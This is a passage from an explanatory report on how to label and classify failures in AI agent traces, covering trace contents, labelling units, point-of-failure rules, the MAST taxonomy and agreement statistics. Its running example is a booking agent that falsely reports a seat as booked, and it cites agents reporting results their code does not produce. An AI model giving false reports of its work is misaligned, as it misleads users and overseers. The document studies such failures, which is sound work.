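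Selection doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Each human group differed from each model on at least 19 verdicts, while the models differed from each other on 11. Each group must therefore have rejected the models' shared verdict on at least eight traces. The labels for the 46 unreviewed traces depend on the models being right when they agree. The estimated rate of wrong verdicts also varied with the reviewer, from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one human group on the same 104 traces. The confidence interval around 15.3% doesn't account for that variation.

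### What a trace must record

A reviewer who can't see the finished work has little basis for overruling the checker. When the researchers removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives, down from 14, and Claude found 6, down from 10. Their agreement on verdicts fell to a kappa of 0.60.

Reviewers also need to know what the agent received. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed traces from systems of cooperating agents, each labelled with the agent and step responsible. The traces contain the agents' outputs but not their full inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers couldn't reliably locate the failure from such logs in at least 21% of cases. They collected 220 failed traces with complete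 inputs and tested how well a model could locate the failure as they hid parts of the record. The model identified the failing step in 30% of traces with everything available, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or background information such as prompts and system design. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell less, from 66% to 54%.

The harness can also produce text that looks like an agent's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a content filter crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 Who&When traces from a system called Magentic-One. In 25 of those 26, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The Who&When labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25. Some of those agents may have made serious mistakes earlier, but reviewers need to know that they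 didn't write the final answer.

Other failures show up only outside the messages. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* points out that an agent can report a result its own code doesn't produce. A reviewer can discover this only by comparing the report with the code and logs.

For the booking agent, a trace ready for labelling would therefore include:

- the user's request, and the prompts and tool documentation the model received;
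- the exact arguments, response, status and time of every call;
- screenshots, if the agent worked through a screen;
- the source of every message, including those from the harness;
- the reservation database at the end of the run, and the rule the checker applied;
- the versions of the model, harness and booking tool.

If something is missing, reviewers should be able to record that the evidence is insufficient instead of guessing.

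### Traces, episodes, steps and text spans

A label can apply to a whole trace, a failure episode, a step or a span of text. A failure episode is one error together with the steps it runs through. Suppose the booking agent reads the request in step 1, then makes six identical calls in steps 2 to 7 with the date in the wrong format. In step 8, it tells the user in one sentence that the seat is booked and in another that the airline has confirmed it. The trace contains three errors, but the number of labels depends on the unit.

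| Unit | Wrong argument | Repetition | False report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace, one label | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Failure episode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Step, one label each | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Text span | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The wrong date appears in six calls, so reviewers label six spans for it, but they label none for repetition because no particular words are wrong. A team that ranked problems by count would start with repetition if it labelled steps and with date formats if it labelled spans.

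The differences are just as large in real data. Reviewers for *AgentRx* marked 295 failures in 44 Magentic-One traces, almost seven per trace. Labelling each step can also count one error several times. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent that mistook nightly prices for two-night totals in five records, which the log lists as five steps. Steps also vary in size, which makes step counts from different systems hard to compare. In one system that *AgentRx* covers, a step contains eight smaller ones on average.

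Text spans work well for marking evidence such as an invented price, but poorly for omissions such as the booking agent's missing lookup. The whole trace is the natural unit for the verdict and for rates such as the share of runs with a false report. But a team that gives each trace only one label loses any other failures in it. In 34 of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that also contributed to the outcome.

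Episodes are usually the best unit for categories because they keep separate errors apart without counting one error many times, but reviewers must agree on where each episode begins and ends. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) records each failure as a range of steps. To score a model's answer, it divides the number of steps that two ranges share by the number of distinct steps they cover together. If one reviewer marks an episode as steps 3 to 7 and another marks it as steps 2 to 7, the overlap is 5/6, or 0.83. A team could set a minimum overlap for treating two reviewers' episodes as the same one, then compare the categories they assigned.

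### Three rules for the point of failure

Reviewers who find the same errors can still disagree about which one caused the failure. For Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues chose the earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one:

step t is decisive if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at t) = 0

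The point of failure is the smallest such t. Which step this is depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues assume that the later actions become correct too, whereas *ReCast* (2026) defines the test as rerunning the system from the corrected step. Suppose the booking agent had looked up the reservation before its closing message and found nothing. If all its later actions were correct, it would fix the date and book the seat, so the missing lookup would be decisive. In a rerun, it might send the same bad date again, and then the missing lookup wouldn't be decisive.

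Errors that the agent later repaired should not count. *AgentRx* looks for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one trace it describes, the step marked in Who&When doesn't meet that test, because the coordinating agent recovered by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only when the coordinating agent later invented a file path. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) uses two checks that human reviewers could also apply: whether a later step fixed the mistake, and whether an unbroken causal path leads from the mistake to the failure.

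Another rule is to choose the most proximal error, the one closest to the outcome. When several steps qualify, *DeFA* (2026) leans toward this rule by comparing how directly each step explains the failure. Chen and colleagues use a related rule, which is to choose the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check it, lets it through, they blame the second. Blaming the second agent draws attention to missing safeguards but can hide where the error came from. In 44 runs that Wang and colleagues labelled "incorrect verification", the original faults included 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and 6 corrupted handoffs between agents. Instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) warn against choosing a later step merely because the failure is easier to see there.

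A third rule is to label the earliest point where a fix could be applied. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had reviewers find the earliest event that was actionable and supported by evidence in the trace. *SearchAuditor* (2026) has a useful rule for when a tool returns bad information: the label goes on the call if the call was wrong, and otherwise on the first decision that misread or misused the result.

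The rules give different answers for the booking agent, and the answers change if the booking service was down.

| Rule | Date in the wrong format | Service down throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Step 2, wrong argument | None, because no action by the agent could have secured a seat |
| Most proximal error | Step 8, false report | Step 8, false report |
| Earliest point where a fix could act | Step 2 if the harness can check dates, otherwise step 3, the first unchanged retry | Step 3 or soon after, where the agent could have stopped and reported the error |

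If the team counts an honest report of an outage as a success, step 8 becomes the earliest decisive error in the second case. The team therefore has to define success before applying the rule.

The earliest decisive error is a good default for finding where failures start, but it may lie somewhere the team can't change. The error closest to the failure helps a team design a last safeguard, such as a required lookup before any confirmation. The third rule leads most directly to a repair, but its labels depend on the tools available. If the team adds a date checker to the harness, the label for the same trace moves from step 3 to step 2, so counts from before and after the change aren't comparable.

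A team can record more than one point of failure. *Failure as a Process* separately marks the decisive error, the point beyond which the agent didn't recover in practice, and the first visible sign of trouble. Marking all three takes longer, but it prevents reviewers from arguing over one step when they are answering different questions.

The choice of rule affects which step is labelled in many traces. Wang and colleagues used a language model to mark the earliest fault that led to the failure in 88 Who&When traces. It chose the same step as the human reviewers in 40 traces, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier steps were usually plans or lists of facts that already contained the wrong assumption. Some of the differences may be the model's mistakes, and the researchers had no human agreement figures for its labelling.

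### How people labelled the failing step

For Who&When, three experts in AI agents divided the 184 traces among themselves. For each trace, one expert named the responsible agent and the failing step, explained the mistake and noted any uncertainty. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of their labels. All three discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and each then checked some of another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per trace.

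The uncertainty rate measures how often the experts doubted their own labels, not how often they disagreed. Only one expert labelled each trace in the first round, so there were no independent pairs of labels for calculating kappa. The written guidelines also differ from the formal definition, which is based on the earliest decisive error. Reviewers following the guidelines choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then a step by that agent, so they could miss an earlier, less striking error by another agent that was decisive.

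*LongRCA Bench* measures agreement between independent reviewers on much longer traces, which average 156 steps. Its 22 reviewers, all computer science students, produced 310 pairs of labels, with both labels in a pair covering the same trace. They chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. They agreed on which role in the system was responsible more often, in 66.1% of pairs. Chen and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap, with an alpha of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. Luan and colleagues found higher agreement on the step, with all three reviewers choosing the same event in 74% of traces. A team that only needs to know which component to repair can ask reviewers for just that and avoid much of the disagreement.

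### One label or several

Giving each trace a single primary label makes the category totals add up and requires reviewers to prioritize among failures. *AgentRx* allows exactly one category at the critical step, and three reviewers reached an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 traces. But 68% of its Magentic-One traces contained at least two failures, and the primary label describes only one of them.

Sometimes no single error qualifies for the primary label. Suppose the booking agent wrote the date in the wrong format and also used an expired card. Correcting either mistake alone would leave the user without a seat, so neither is decisive. *DCFA* (2026) handles joint causes by choosing the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. That works only if the team can measure partial success, because when the only outcomes are a seat or no seat, neither correction alone reduces the failure.

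In et al. keep every step that any reviewer marked and rank the steps by how many reviewers marked them. This preserves reasonable disagreement and gives engineers an order in which to investigate. But it can rank a correctly marked step last if only one reviewer marked it.

A compromise is to record every failure and mark one as primary. Luan and colleagues had reviewers assign every applicable category and then choose a primary one. *BenchTrace* separates core failures, which caused the run to fail or prevented a large gain, from marginal ones. Each reviewer could mark at most three core failures per trace, and the final average ranged from 1.7 to 4.2 across tasks.

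For most teams, the best arrangement is to give each episode one category and use a written rule to choose one primary episode per trace. The booking agent's wrong argument, repetition and false report then each get a label, and reviewers choose among them only when selecting the primary episode. Reviewers could still label step 8 as either "missing verification" or "false report", because the agent skipped the lookup and made the false claim in the same message. The codebook needs either a boundary rule for choosing between these labels or separate questions about what the agent omitted and what it told the user.

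The team should report the number of primary episodes separately from the total. Repetition will rarely be primary under the earliest-decisive-error rule, because something else usually went wrong first. A team that looked only at primary labels could conclude that its agents seldom repeat themselves.

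## Deriving categories from agent traces

Once a team has decided what receives a label, it needs a list of categories. It can build one from its own traces, start from a theory of how agents fail, or adapt a published list. MAST was built from traces and later studies often reuse it, so its history shows both how to build such a list and what happens when other people apply it to new systems.

### From notes to categories

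Researchers who derive failure categories from traces usually use grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss published in 1967. They develop the categories from the data instead of testing ideas they had beforehand. Cemri and colleagues built MAST this way. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reports 45 failure patterns found with the same approach in agents that carry out scientific research.

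The work starts with varied traces. Cemri and colleagues chose systems with different purposes and structures, and ran each on tasks it was designed for. Reviewers then read the traces without a preset list of categories and write free notes on what went wrong, a step known as open coding. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against imposing headings such as planning, retrieval and tool use before reading, although these may emerge later.

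Suppose reviewers write one note on each of four customer-service traces:

- Booking: the agent sent the same call six times and got the same error each time.
- Hotel: the agent ran the same search four times and found nothing each time.
- Address change: the agent looked up the customer's address again after already finding it.
- Refund: the agent told the user that the refund had gone through, but no refund exists.

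The reviewers compare each new note with the earlier ones, which grounded theorists call constant comparison. They group the hotel note with the booking note because both agents kept retrying a step that had failed. The address agent also looped, but it repeated a step that had worked. A limit on failed retries would have stopped only the first two loops, so the reviewers split repetition into two categories. When they read the refund note, they remember that the booking agent also announced a success that never happened. They add a note for that failure and group it with the refund note as false reports.

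Li and colleagues also merged and split categories by mechanism and remedy, and they revisited their earlier records after every such change. Without that step, the first traces keep labels based on outdated definitions. The team froze the codebook once a full pass showed that every recurring failure had a category.

### Starting from theory or an existing list

*AgentAsk* (2025) started from research on human teamwork, including the theory that coordination depends on frequent, timely and accurate communication. Annotators then examined 824 logs from multi-agent systems, labelled each message between agents, and identified four types of error. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.84, but they also adjudicated labels over several rounds, and a kappa calculated on labels they had already discussed would be too high.

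Categories derived from a theory can form a short list with a clear rationale, but reviewers will look for failures only where the theory predicts them. The booking agent works alone, so a scheme that labels messages between agents does not apply to it.

Published research is also a skewed starting point. Besides their GitHub episodes, Li and colleagues collected 397 failure records from papers. Planning failures made up 8.1% of the records from papers and 0.7% of those from GitHub. Badly formatted input appeared 65 times on GitHub and never in the papers, so a team working only from papers would have no reason to create a category for it. The researchers caution that these figures reflect what people report in each place, which may differ from how often the failures occur.

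Adapting an existing list of failure categories saves time. Dong and colleagues adapted MAST for single agents, keeping its categories for disobeying the task and stopping early. They redefined communication breakdowns between agents as a single agent losing information between steps, and added a category for choosing the wrong control or screen position. Their agreement on categories was low, which suggests that the boundaries of an adapted list still need testing on the new traces.

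### When to stop

Grounded theorists stop at saturation, when new traces add nothing to the list. A team can easily reach this point too early. If a failure occurs in 1% of traces, a team that reads 150 random traces still has a 22% chance of never seeing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* repeats a recommendation to begin with at least 100 traces but notes that nobody has measured whether 100 is the right number. A random sample of 100 traces has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure that occurs in 3% of runs.

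A team can test for saturation by freezing the list of categories, drawing a fresh random batch of traces and counting the failures that fit no category. If 20 traces contain none, up to 14% of all traces could still contain an unlisted failure, at 95% confidence. If 60 traces contain none, that limit falls to 5%.

Li and colleagues ran a check of this kind on 69 failure records from papers that appeared after their original search. All but one fitted an existing type, and the exception described a "context collapse". This is encouraging, but the records came from only 12 papers and none came from GitHub, where the failures look different. The codebook also has general types for failures whose source is clear but whose exact kind isn't, which makes it easier to find a match.

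*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) sets out a more explicit procedure. A team first decides what its taxonomy is for. *Accelerating Entrepreneurial Decision-Making Through Hybrid Intelligence* (2021), which follows the method, explains that this step guards against "naive empiricism", in which researchers collect characteristics and hope a pattern emerges. The team then writes down its stopping conditions and works in rounds, each starting from either data or concepts. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025), for example, started from real conversations with AI systems and switched to concepts in the third round.

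After each round, the team checks two kinds of condition. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) describes the objective ones as showing whether the work is finished and the subjective ones as concerning its quality. The objective conditions that *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026) adopts, together with one from *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), translate easily to agent failures:

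- The team has examined all its traces or a representative sample.
- It added, merged and split no categories in the last round.
- No two categories are duplicates.
- Every category has at least one real example.

The subjective conditions require the taxonomy to be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. "Robust" means that the categories separate cases well enough to be of interest. Concision and comprehensiveness conflict. MAST has 14 categories, which a reviewer can learn in an afternoon, while Li and colleagues' taxonomy has 65.

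One person working alone could meet all of these conditions with categories that nobody else can apply. A team therefore needs another stopping condition: agreement between independent reviewers on how to classify the same cases. Cemri and colleagues made this agreement central to their work on MAST.

### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

MAST covers systems in which several agents exchange messages to complete one task. Its categories come from more than 150 traces, with over 30 from each of five frameworks. HyperAgent, ChatDev and MetaGPT simulate software teams. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as email or music. AG2 is a general framework for building agents, and the researchers tested it on mathematics problems. Six expert annotators each spent more than 20 hours on the traces.

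Cemri and colleagues saw many cases of inefficiency but deliberately left them out of their list of failures to concentrate on whether agents complete tasks correctly. In one AppWorld trace, the agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs from a playlist, although a single request could have fetched them all. A team worried about computing costs would have built a different list from the same traces.

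The final list has 14 categories in three groups. The right-hand column is worked out from the published percentages.

| Group | Category | Published share | Implied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 10.98% | 66 |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 0.50% | 3 |
| | Repeating steps | 17.14% | 103 |
| | Losing conversation history | 3.33% | 20 |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 9.82% | 59 |
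| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.33% | 14 |
| | Not asking for clarification | 11.65% | 70 |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.15% | 43 |
| | Withholding information | 1.66% | 10 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.17% | 1 |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.98% | 84 |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 7.82% | 47 |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 6.82% | 41 |
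| | Incorrect verification | 6.66% | 40 |

The shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, even though a trace can have several labels, so they are shares of labels rather than traces. All 14 match whole-number counts out of 601 labels, or about three for each of the 200 or so traces in the full collection, some of which a language model labelled. Each label records that a category is present in a trace, so the 103 labels for repeated steps, 17% of the total, would mean that about half the traces contained this failure.

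A failure's share of all labels also depends on how often other failures occur. If developers eliminated repeated steps and nothing else changed, the share for agents acting against their own reasoning would rise from 14% to 17% with no additional cases. A team comparing two versions of an agent should therefore report the share of traces with each failure, not the share of labels.

### What a kappa of 0.88 shows

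Three annotators tested the draft list in rounds. In the first, they independently labelled the same five traces and reached a kappa of only 0.24. They then rewrote definitions and added, removed, merged and split categories until they agreed on which failures were present in each trace. In the second round, they labelled five new traces, one from each framework, and reached 0.92. In the third, they applied the same definitions to five more and reached 0.84.

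Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 and describe the study as covering 15 traces. The kappa equals the average of the last two rounds, so it appears to be based on ten of those traces. Leaving out the first round is reasonable because the definitions changed after it.

Using fresh traces was a strength of the design, because reviewers can easily agree about traces they have already discussed. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reports a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds but describes a single sample of 50 traces. If its three experts relabelled the same traces each round, the kappa partly measures their memory of earlier discussions.

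Cemri and colleagues measured agreement on fresh traces, but the annotators were the same people who had rewritten the definitions. They had spent about ten hours resolving disagreements. Some of what they settled went into the codebook, but some may have remained unwritten, so we can't tell how much of the rise in agreement from 0.24 to 0.92 came from the codebook itself. To find out, a team would have to give the codebook to people who had taken no part in the discussions. Li and colleagues came closer to this with a second annotator, who practised on separate material and then labelled 150 GitHub episodes without seeing the earlier labels. Agreement on the type of failure was 0.65. The two results aren't directly comparable, since choosing among 65 types is harder than answering 14 yes-or-no questions, but 0.65 is probably a better guide to what a newcomer would achieve with a long list.

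The small sample affects the overall kappa less than it might seem, because ten traces and 14 categories give 140 yes-or-no answers per reviewer. If the researchers pooled these answers and about three categories applied to each trace, a kappa of 0.88 means two reviewers disagreed on about six of the 140. McHugh's formula then gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.98. The true interval is probably wider, because answers about the same trace aren't independent.

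Ten traces are far too few to assess agreement on individual categories. At the rates in the table, they would contain about five cases of repeated steps, one of lost conversation history, and most likely none in which an agent disobeyed its role or ignored another agent's input. The 0.88 is good evidence that these three people understood the common categories the same way, but it provides almost no evidence about the rare ones.

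Cemri and colleagues also tested the finished list on two systems they had not used to derive it. They ran OpenManus on exam questions and Magentic-One on general research tasks, and agreement between reviewers was 0.79. This modest drop suggests that the definitions also work for other multi-agent systems. The test doesn't show whether the list is complete, because reviewers can agree on all 14 categories while missing a failure that fits none of them.

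### Where MAST's categories stop fitting

In each system used to develop MAST, the agents share one goal and work for the same user. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that represent different people or organisations, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. Each agent has documents, tools and instructions that the others can't see. They collected more than 2,500 runs from 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations.

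The researchers first used software to tag events such as one agent contacting another. They then applied open coding to the traces until no new categories emerged, and checked important tags against logs of what each agent had done. This produced A2-Failures, a list of 20 categories covering how agents find and delegate work, keep their records consistent, check claims and behave toward the party they represent. The researchers compared each category with its nearest equivalent in MAST.

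| Relation to MAST | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs in both settings | 5 | Submitting the result before another agent has replied |
| More acute between separate parties | 6 | Treating another agent's report of evidence as the evidence |
| Changes meaning | 2 | Revealing private information to the other side |
| No equivalent | 7 | Declaring a document unavailable when an agent nobody asked has it |

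The MAST categories that change meaning are the most awkward to reuse. Withholding information is a failure when agents share a goal, but a negotiating agent is supposed to keep its client's limits private. In one scenario, two agents settled a dispute over poor service and passed all ten checks on the outcome, although the vendor's agent had revealed a confidential finding about the cause of one incident. A reviewer using MAST would have no category for that disclosure and might fault the vendor's agent in another run for keeping the finding private.

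Shekkizhar and colleagues also conclude that three of MAST's categories can't arise in their setting: repeating steps, losing conversation history and restarting the conversation. Together these account for 23% of MAST's labels. They argue that all three presuppose a shared process, whereas in their setting each agent keeps its own record. This is convincing for conversation history but less so for repetition. The booking agent repeated itself while working alone, and A2-Failures has a category for failing to use another agent's reply, whose examples include agents that keep asking a question after learning that the answer is unavailable. Whether repetition can arise in this setting depends on how broadly one reads MAST's definition.

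A2-Failures excludes general model errors by design, so it can supplement a general taxonomy but not replace one. It also reports no agreement score, so it's unclear whether other reviewers could tell its finer categories apart. For example, one category covers an agent that notices a contradiction but doesn't act on it, and another covers an agent that has all the facts but never draws the conclusion. Reviewers would have to infer the difference from what the agent wrote.

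*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) found different gaps. Its agents solve simulated escape rooms by picking out a real clue among fakes, solving a math or coding problem, and using the answer to adjust an instrument such as a clock. The correct result of every action is known in advance, so software can label errors at each step without human reviewers. Ma and colleagues mapped these errors to MAST and added two groups. One covers a single agent's abilities and has two categories: falling for a distractor and faulty reasoning. The other covers errors that follow from earlier errors. Faulty reasoning and these follow-on errors were the dominant categories for all five language models tested.

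The tasks and labelling rules explain part of this result. The puzzles contain difficult calculations and deliberate traps, while the fixed order of work leaves agents little room to misunderstand one another. Under the labelling rules, any failure after the first on a puzzle counts as a follow-on error, even if it would have happened anyway. Miscalculating a reading and then making an unrelated unit mistake would count as one reasoning error and one follow-on error.

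Some of the fixed rules also produce labels that make little sense. When an agent gives a tool the wrong arguments, Ma and colleagues' rules assign the failure to MAST's category for ignoring another agent's input. That label would be wrong every time for the booking agent's badly formatted date, because no other agent was involved.

### One general list or one for each system

A general list of failure categories lets people compare systems. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses MAST's 14 categories unchanged to describe failures in teams of agents that adapt how they collaborate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the same categories to agents that can consult a stronger model. On software tasks, these agents often ignored the advice if they had not chosen when to ask for it. This was much less common on a second benchmark, τ²-bench. Only one of MAST's 601 implied labels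 is for ignoring another agent's input, so a team that had deleted that category as too rare would have missed this result.

*Ask Your Advisor* also warns about such comparisons. Several MAST categories can occur only if agents communicate, so an agent that never consults anyone will have no such failures, however badly it would have handled advice. A team should record "not applicable" for these categories instead of zero. The tasks need to match too. Cemri and colleagues found that AppWorld often stopped too early and OpenManus often repeated steps, but the two systems were given different tasks, so these profiles don't show which design is better.

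The argument for giving each system its own list of failures is that general lists omit too many. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that nobody can name the failures of particular roles and domains before seeing the system. The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who matched their 65 failure types to MAST's categories and found that 63% of their GitHub episodes belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. They also inspected 50 episodes individually and judged that MAST couldn't describe 39 of them.

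Those numbers are uncertain. Matching by type suggested that MAST couldn't express 33 of the same 50 episodes, and the two methods agreed on only 36. These totals imply that both methods found 29 episodes inexpressible and 7 expressible, which gives a kappa of 0.32. Whether a failure fits a category is a judgement, and careful methods can give different answers. GitHub reports also contain many faults in outside tools, which MAST wasn't designed to classify. In all of these comparisons, the people judging MAST's coverage were also proposing their own categories. Still, researchers in three quite different settings found common failures for which MAST had no good category.

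Studies that start from the same list of categories are also less comparable in practice than they appear, because researchers adapt the list in different ways. Dong and colleagues placed bad tool arguments under a category they derived from MAST's "acting against its own reasoning", while Ma and colleagues mapped them to "ignoring another agent's input". Dong and colleagues also divided repeated steps between two categories. Ma and colleagues used the original repeated-steps category for an agent that selects a puzzle it has already solved, and Shekkizhar and colleagues said the failure can't occur in their setting. Combining counts from these studies would therefore add up different failures under the same names.

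A team building a taxonomy for its own agents should therefore start with its own traces, then check published lists for anything it missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a project whose early taxonomy omitted the failures that dominated its traces, even though public taxonomies covered related categories. To compare its agents with other systems, the team can then assign each local category to a broader one and publish those assignments, along with the share of failures that had no broader category. The booking team might keep "date in the wrong format" as a local category for engineers to work from, and place it under Li and colleagues' broader "tool misuse" so that a manager could count such failures across several agents.

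## One question per label: what software defect classification shows

A list of categories built from real traces can still mix answers to different questions. For the booking agent, "tool failure" names the part that broke, "repetition" describes what the agent did next, and "false report" describes what it told the user. Even with clearer definitions of the three categories, reviewers won't know which question to answer. In the early 1990s, researchers at IBM dealt with a similar problem in classifying software defects by asking each question separately.

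### How Orthogonal Defect Classification works

*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) compares a defect's labels to the x, y and z coordinates of a point. Each axis of the scheme (ODC) represents one question and has a short list of mutually exclusive answers, so only one answer per axis should fit a defect.

The most widely used axis is defect type, which asks what the programmer changed to correct the defect.

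| Defect type | What the correction changed |
|---|---|
| Function | A major capability, an interface with users or other products, or a global data structure; needs a formal design change |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as those that set a starting value |
| Interface | Communication with other components, for example through a list of parameters |
| Checking | Logic that should have validated data before using it |
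| Timing/serialization | The management of shared or real-time resources |
| Build/package/merge | Version control, libraries or the management of changes |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |
| Algorithm | A procedure or local data structure; needs no design change |

The programmer also records whether the faulty element was missing or incorrect. Suppose a booking program crashes when a user leaves the date blank. If the programmer adds a test for blank dates, the defect is "checking, missing". If they give the date a default value instead, it is "assignment, missing". The label depends on the correction, which the programmer knows because they have just made it.

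Chillarege and colleagues contrast this with asking programmers at which stage of development a defect arose. They regard the programmers' answers as opinions, because programmers have to step back from the work and guess. ODC derives the stage from the defect's type. A function defect points to high-level design, even if a tester finds it just before release, and a timing defect points to low-level design. The person labelling the defect records something they know, and an analyst infers the stage later. A team studying agents could ask whether the second tool call differed from the first, instead of whether the agent reasoned badly.

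*An Industrial Case Study of Implementing and Validating Defect Classification* (Freimut, Denger and Ketterer, 2005) notes that the full scheme has eight axes. The person who finds a defect fills in three: the activity under way, the trigger (the condition that exposed the defect) and the impact on the customer. The person who fixes it fills in the other five, including the type, so nobody has to answer a question before the evidence exists.

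This division of work would suit the booking agent. A reviewer reading the trace can record that checking the airline's database exposed the failure and that the user has no seat. After fixing the failure, an engineer can record what had to change. But engineers don't always fix a failure where it began. If the engineer adds a date checker to the harness, the label will be the harness even though the model wrote the bad date. Many agent failures also never get their own fix, so this axis would often stay blank.

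Chillarege and colleagues gave each axis only a few categories because they expected people to distinguish among them more accurately. They also required the categories to cover every kind of defect the team wants to draw conclusions about. Their first pilot used five defect types, but they later settled on eight, partly because the pilot program ran its operations one at a time and so had no timing defects. Freimut and colleagues recommend five to nine categories per axis, arguing that short-term memory holds about that many items. This is a weak reason for a limit when reviewers have the codebook open.

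### How well people agree on software defects

Chillarege and colleagues expected labels based on how a defect was fixed to be accurate. El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, knew of no systematic test of such schemes, so they ran one at a German company developing a data-analysis program. They dropped the timing and algorithm types, which hardly applied there, and added others, such as naming conventions, to make 11 types in total.

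Three inspectors worked in two pairs, and one member of each pair had written the code under inspection. Both members looked for defects and labelled them separately before comparing notes. One pair reached a kappa of 0.66 on 99 defects, and the other reached 0.82 on 41. McHugh's formula gives rough 95% intervals of 0.54 to 0.78 and 0.65 to 0.99, so the difference between the pairs may be due to chance.

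The first pair often disagreed about whether a defect was "assignment" or "data", and developers also found these hard to tell apart. This may be because the codebook listed declarations under both. Merging the two types raised the first pair's kappa to 0.73 and left the second pair's at 0.82.

These kappas probably overstate somewhat how consistently people can apply the scheme. They cover only the defects that both inspectors found, which were 23% of the 605, and a defect that two people notice may be easier to classify. In the second set, 27 of the 41 were documentation defects such as missing comments. El Emam and Wieczorek simulated labels for the remaining defects and almost always got a kappa above 0.6. But they based those labels on how each inspector had classified the defects they did find, so the simulation can't show whether the others were harder to classify.

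Later studies with less experienced people were less encouraging. Falessi and Cantone's *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification* describes a 2004 experiment in which Kennet Henningsson and Claes Wohlin asked eight people to classify 30 defects from a repository. All eight had at least a master's degree but little experience classifying defects, and the results suggested that the label depended on who assigned it.

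Falessi and Cantone then ran a much larger experiment in 2006. They gave 112 second-year students six hours of training and 24 short pieces of code, each with one planted defect and comments showing the correction. The students chose among six ODC types. On average, 69% of them gave a defect its most common label.

That share was 54% for defects unlike any the students had seen in training and 89% for those with at least two similar examples. The chance that two students gave the same label rose from 40% to 83%. All the students attended the same lectures, so this compares different defects, and the ones with examples may have been easier. The 54% is probably the better guide to how newly trained reviewers would handle an unfamiliar failure. Falessi and Cantone also had no answer key, so the most common label could have been wrong.

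The students expressed doubt far less often than they disagreed. When unsure, they could leave a defect blank or give it two types, but they gave a single type 97% of the time. Single labels that differed from the most common one were about ten times as frequent as blanks and double labels combined. A team that asks for a second review only when the first reviewer feels unsure would therefore miss most disagreements of this kind.

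Students had the most trouble with "algorithm". When the most common label for a defect was "algorithm", only 48% of students chose it, compared with 83% for "checking". They also confused it with "assignment" and "checking", as Henningsson and Wohlin's participants had. The definition covers problems of efficiency or correctness, which could describe almost any defect. Freimut and colleagues quote a similar complaint, "to me everything is a logic defect", about schemes that companies write for themselves.

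The lowest agreement comes from *Classification of code updates* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code. In it, the software researcher Derek Jones reanalysed the labels five people had given to 962 defects from the Compendium project and 675 from Mozilla. He measured agreement with Conger's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to groups in which everyone labels every case. The 95% intervals were 0.26 to 0.29 for Compendium and 0.28 to 0.33 for Mozilla.

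### Why the results differ

El Emam and Wieczorek's inspectors had 11 categories to choose from and Jones's five raters had 13, so the number of categories can't explain much of the gap between these studies. But the inspectors classified what was wrong with the code, while the five raters used ODC's impact axis to classify how a defect affects the customer, with categories such as reliability, usability, installability and migration. One defect can easily affect a customer in several of these ways.

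The groups also differed in how well they knew the software. One inspector in each pair had written the code, and the other was examining it closely. The five raters were apparently outsiders with only the text of the defect reports, and Jones suspects that they didn't know the software well enough to recognise, for example, a migration problem. In ODC, the person who finds the defect records its impact, having at least seen what happened.

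Seeing the correction doesn't guarantee agreement on a defect's type either. Falessi and Cantone's students could see what had changed in the code for every defect, but two students still agreed on the type only 40% of the time when the defects were unlike their training examples.

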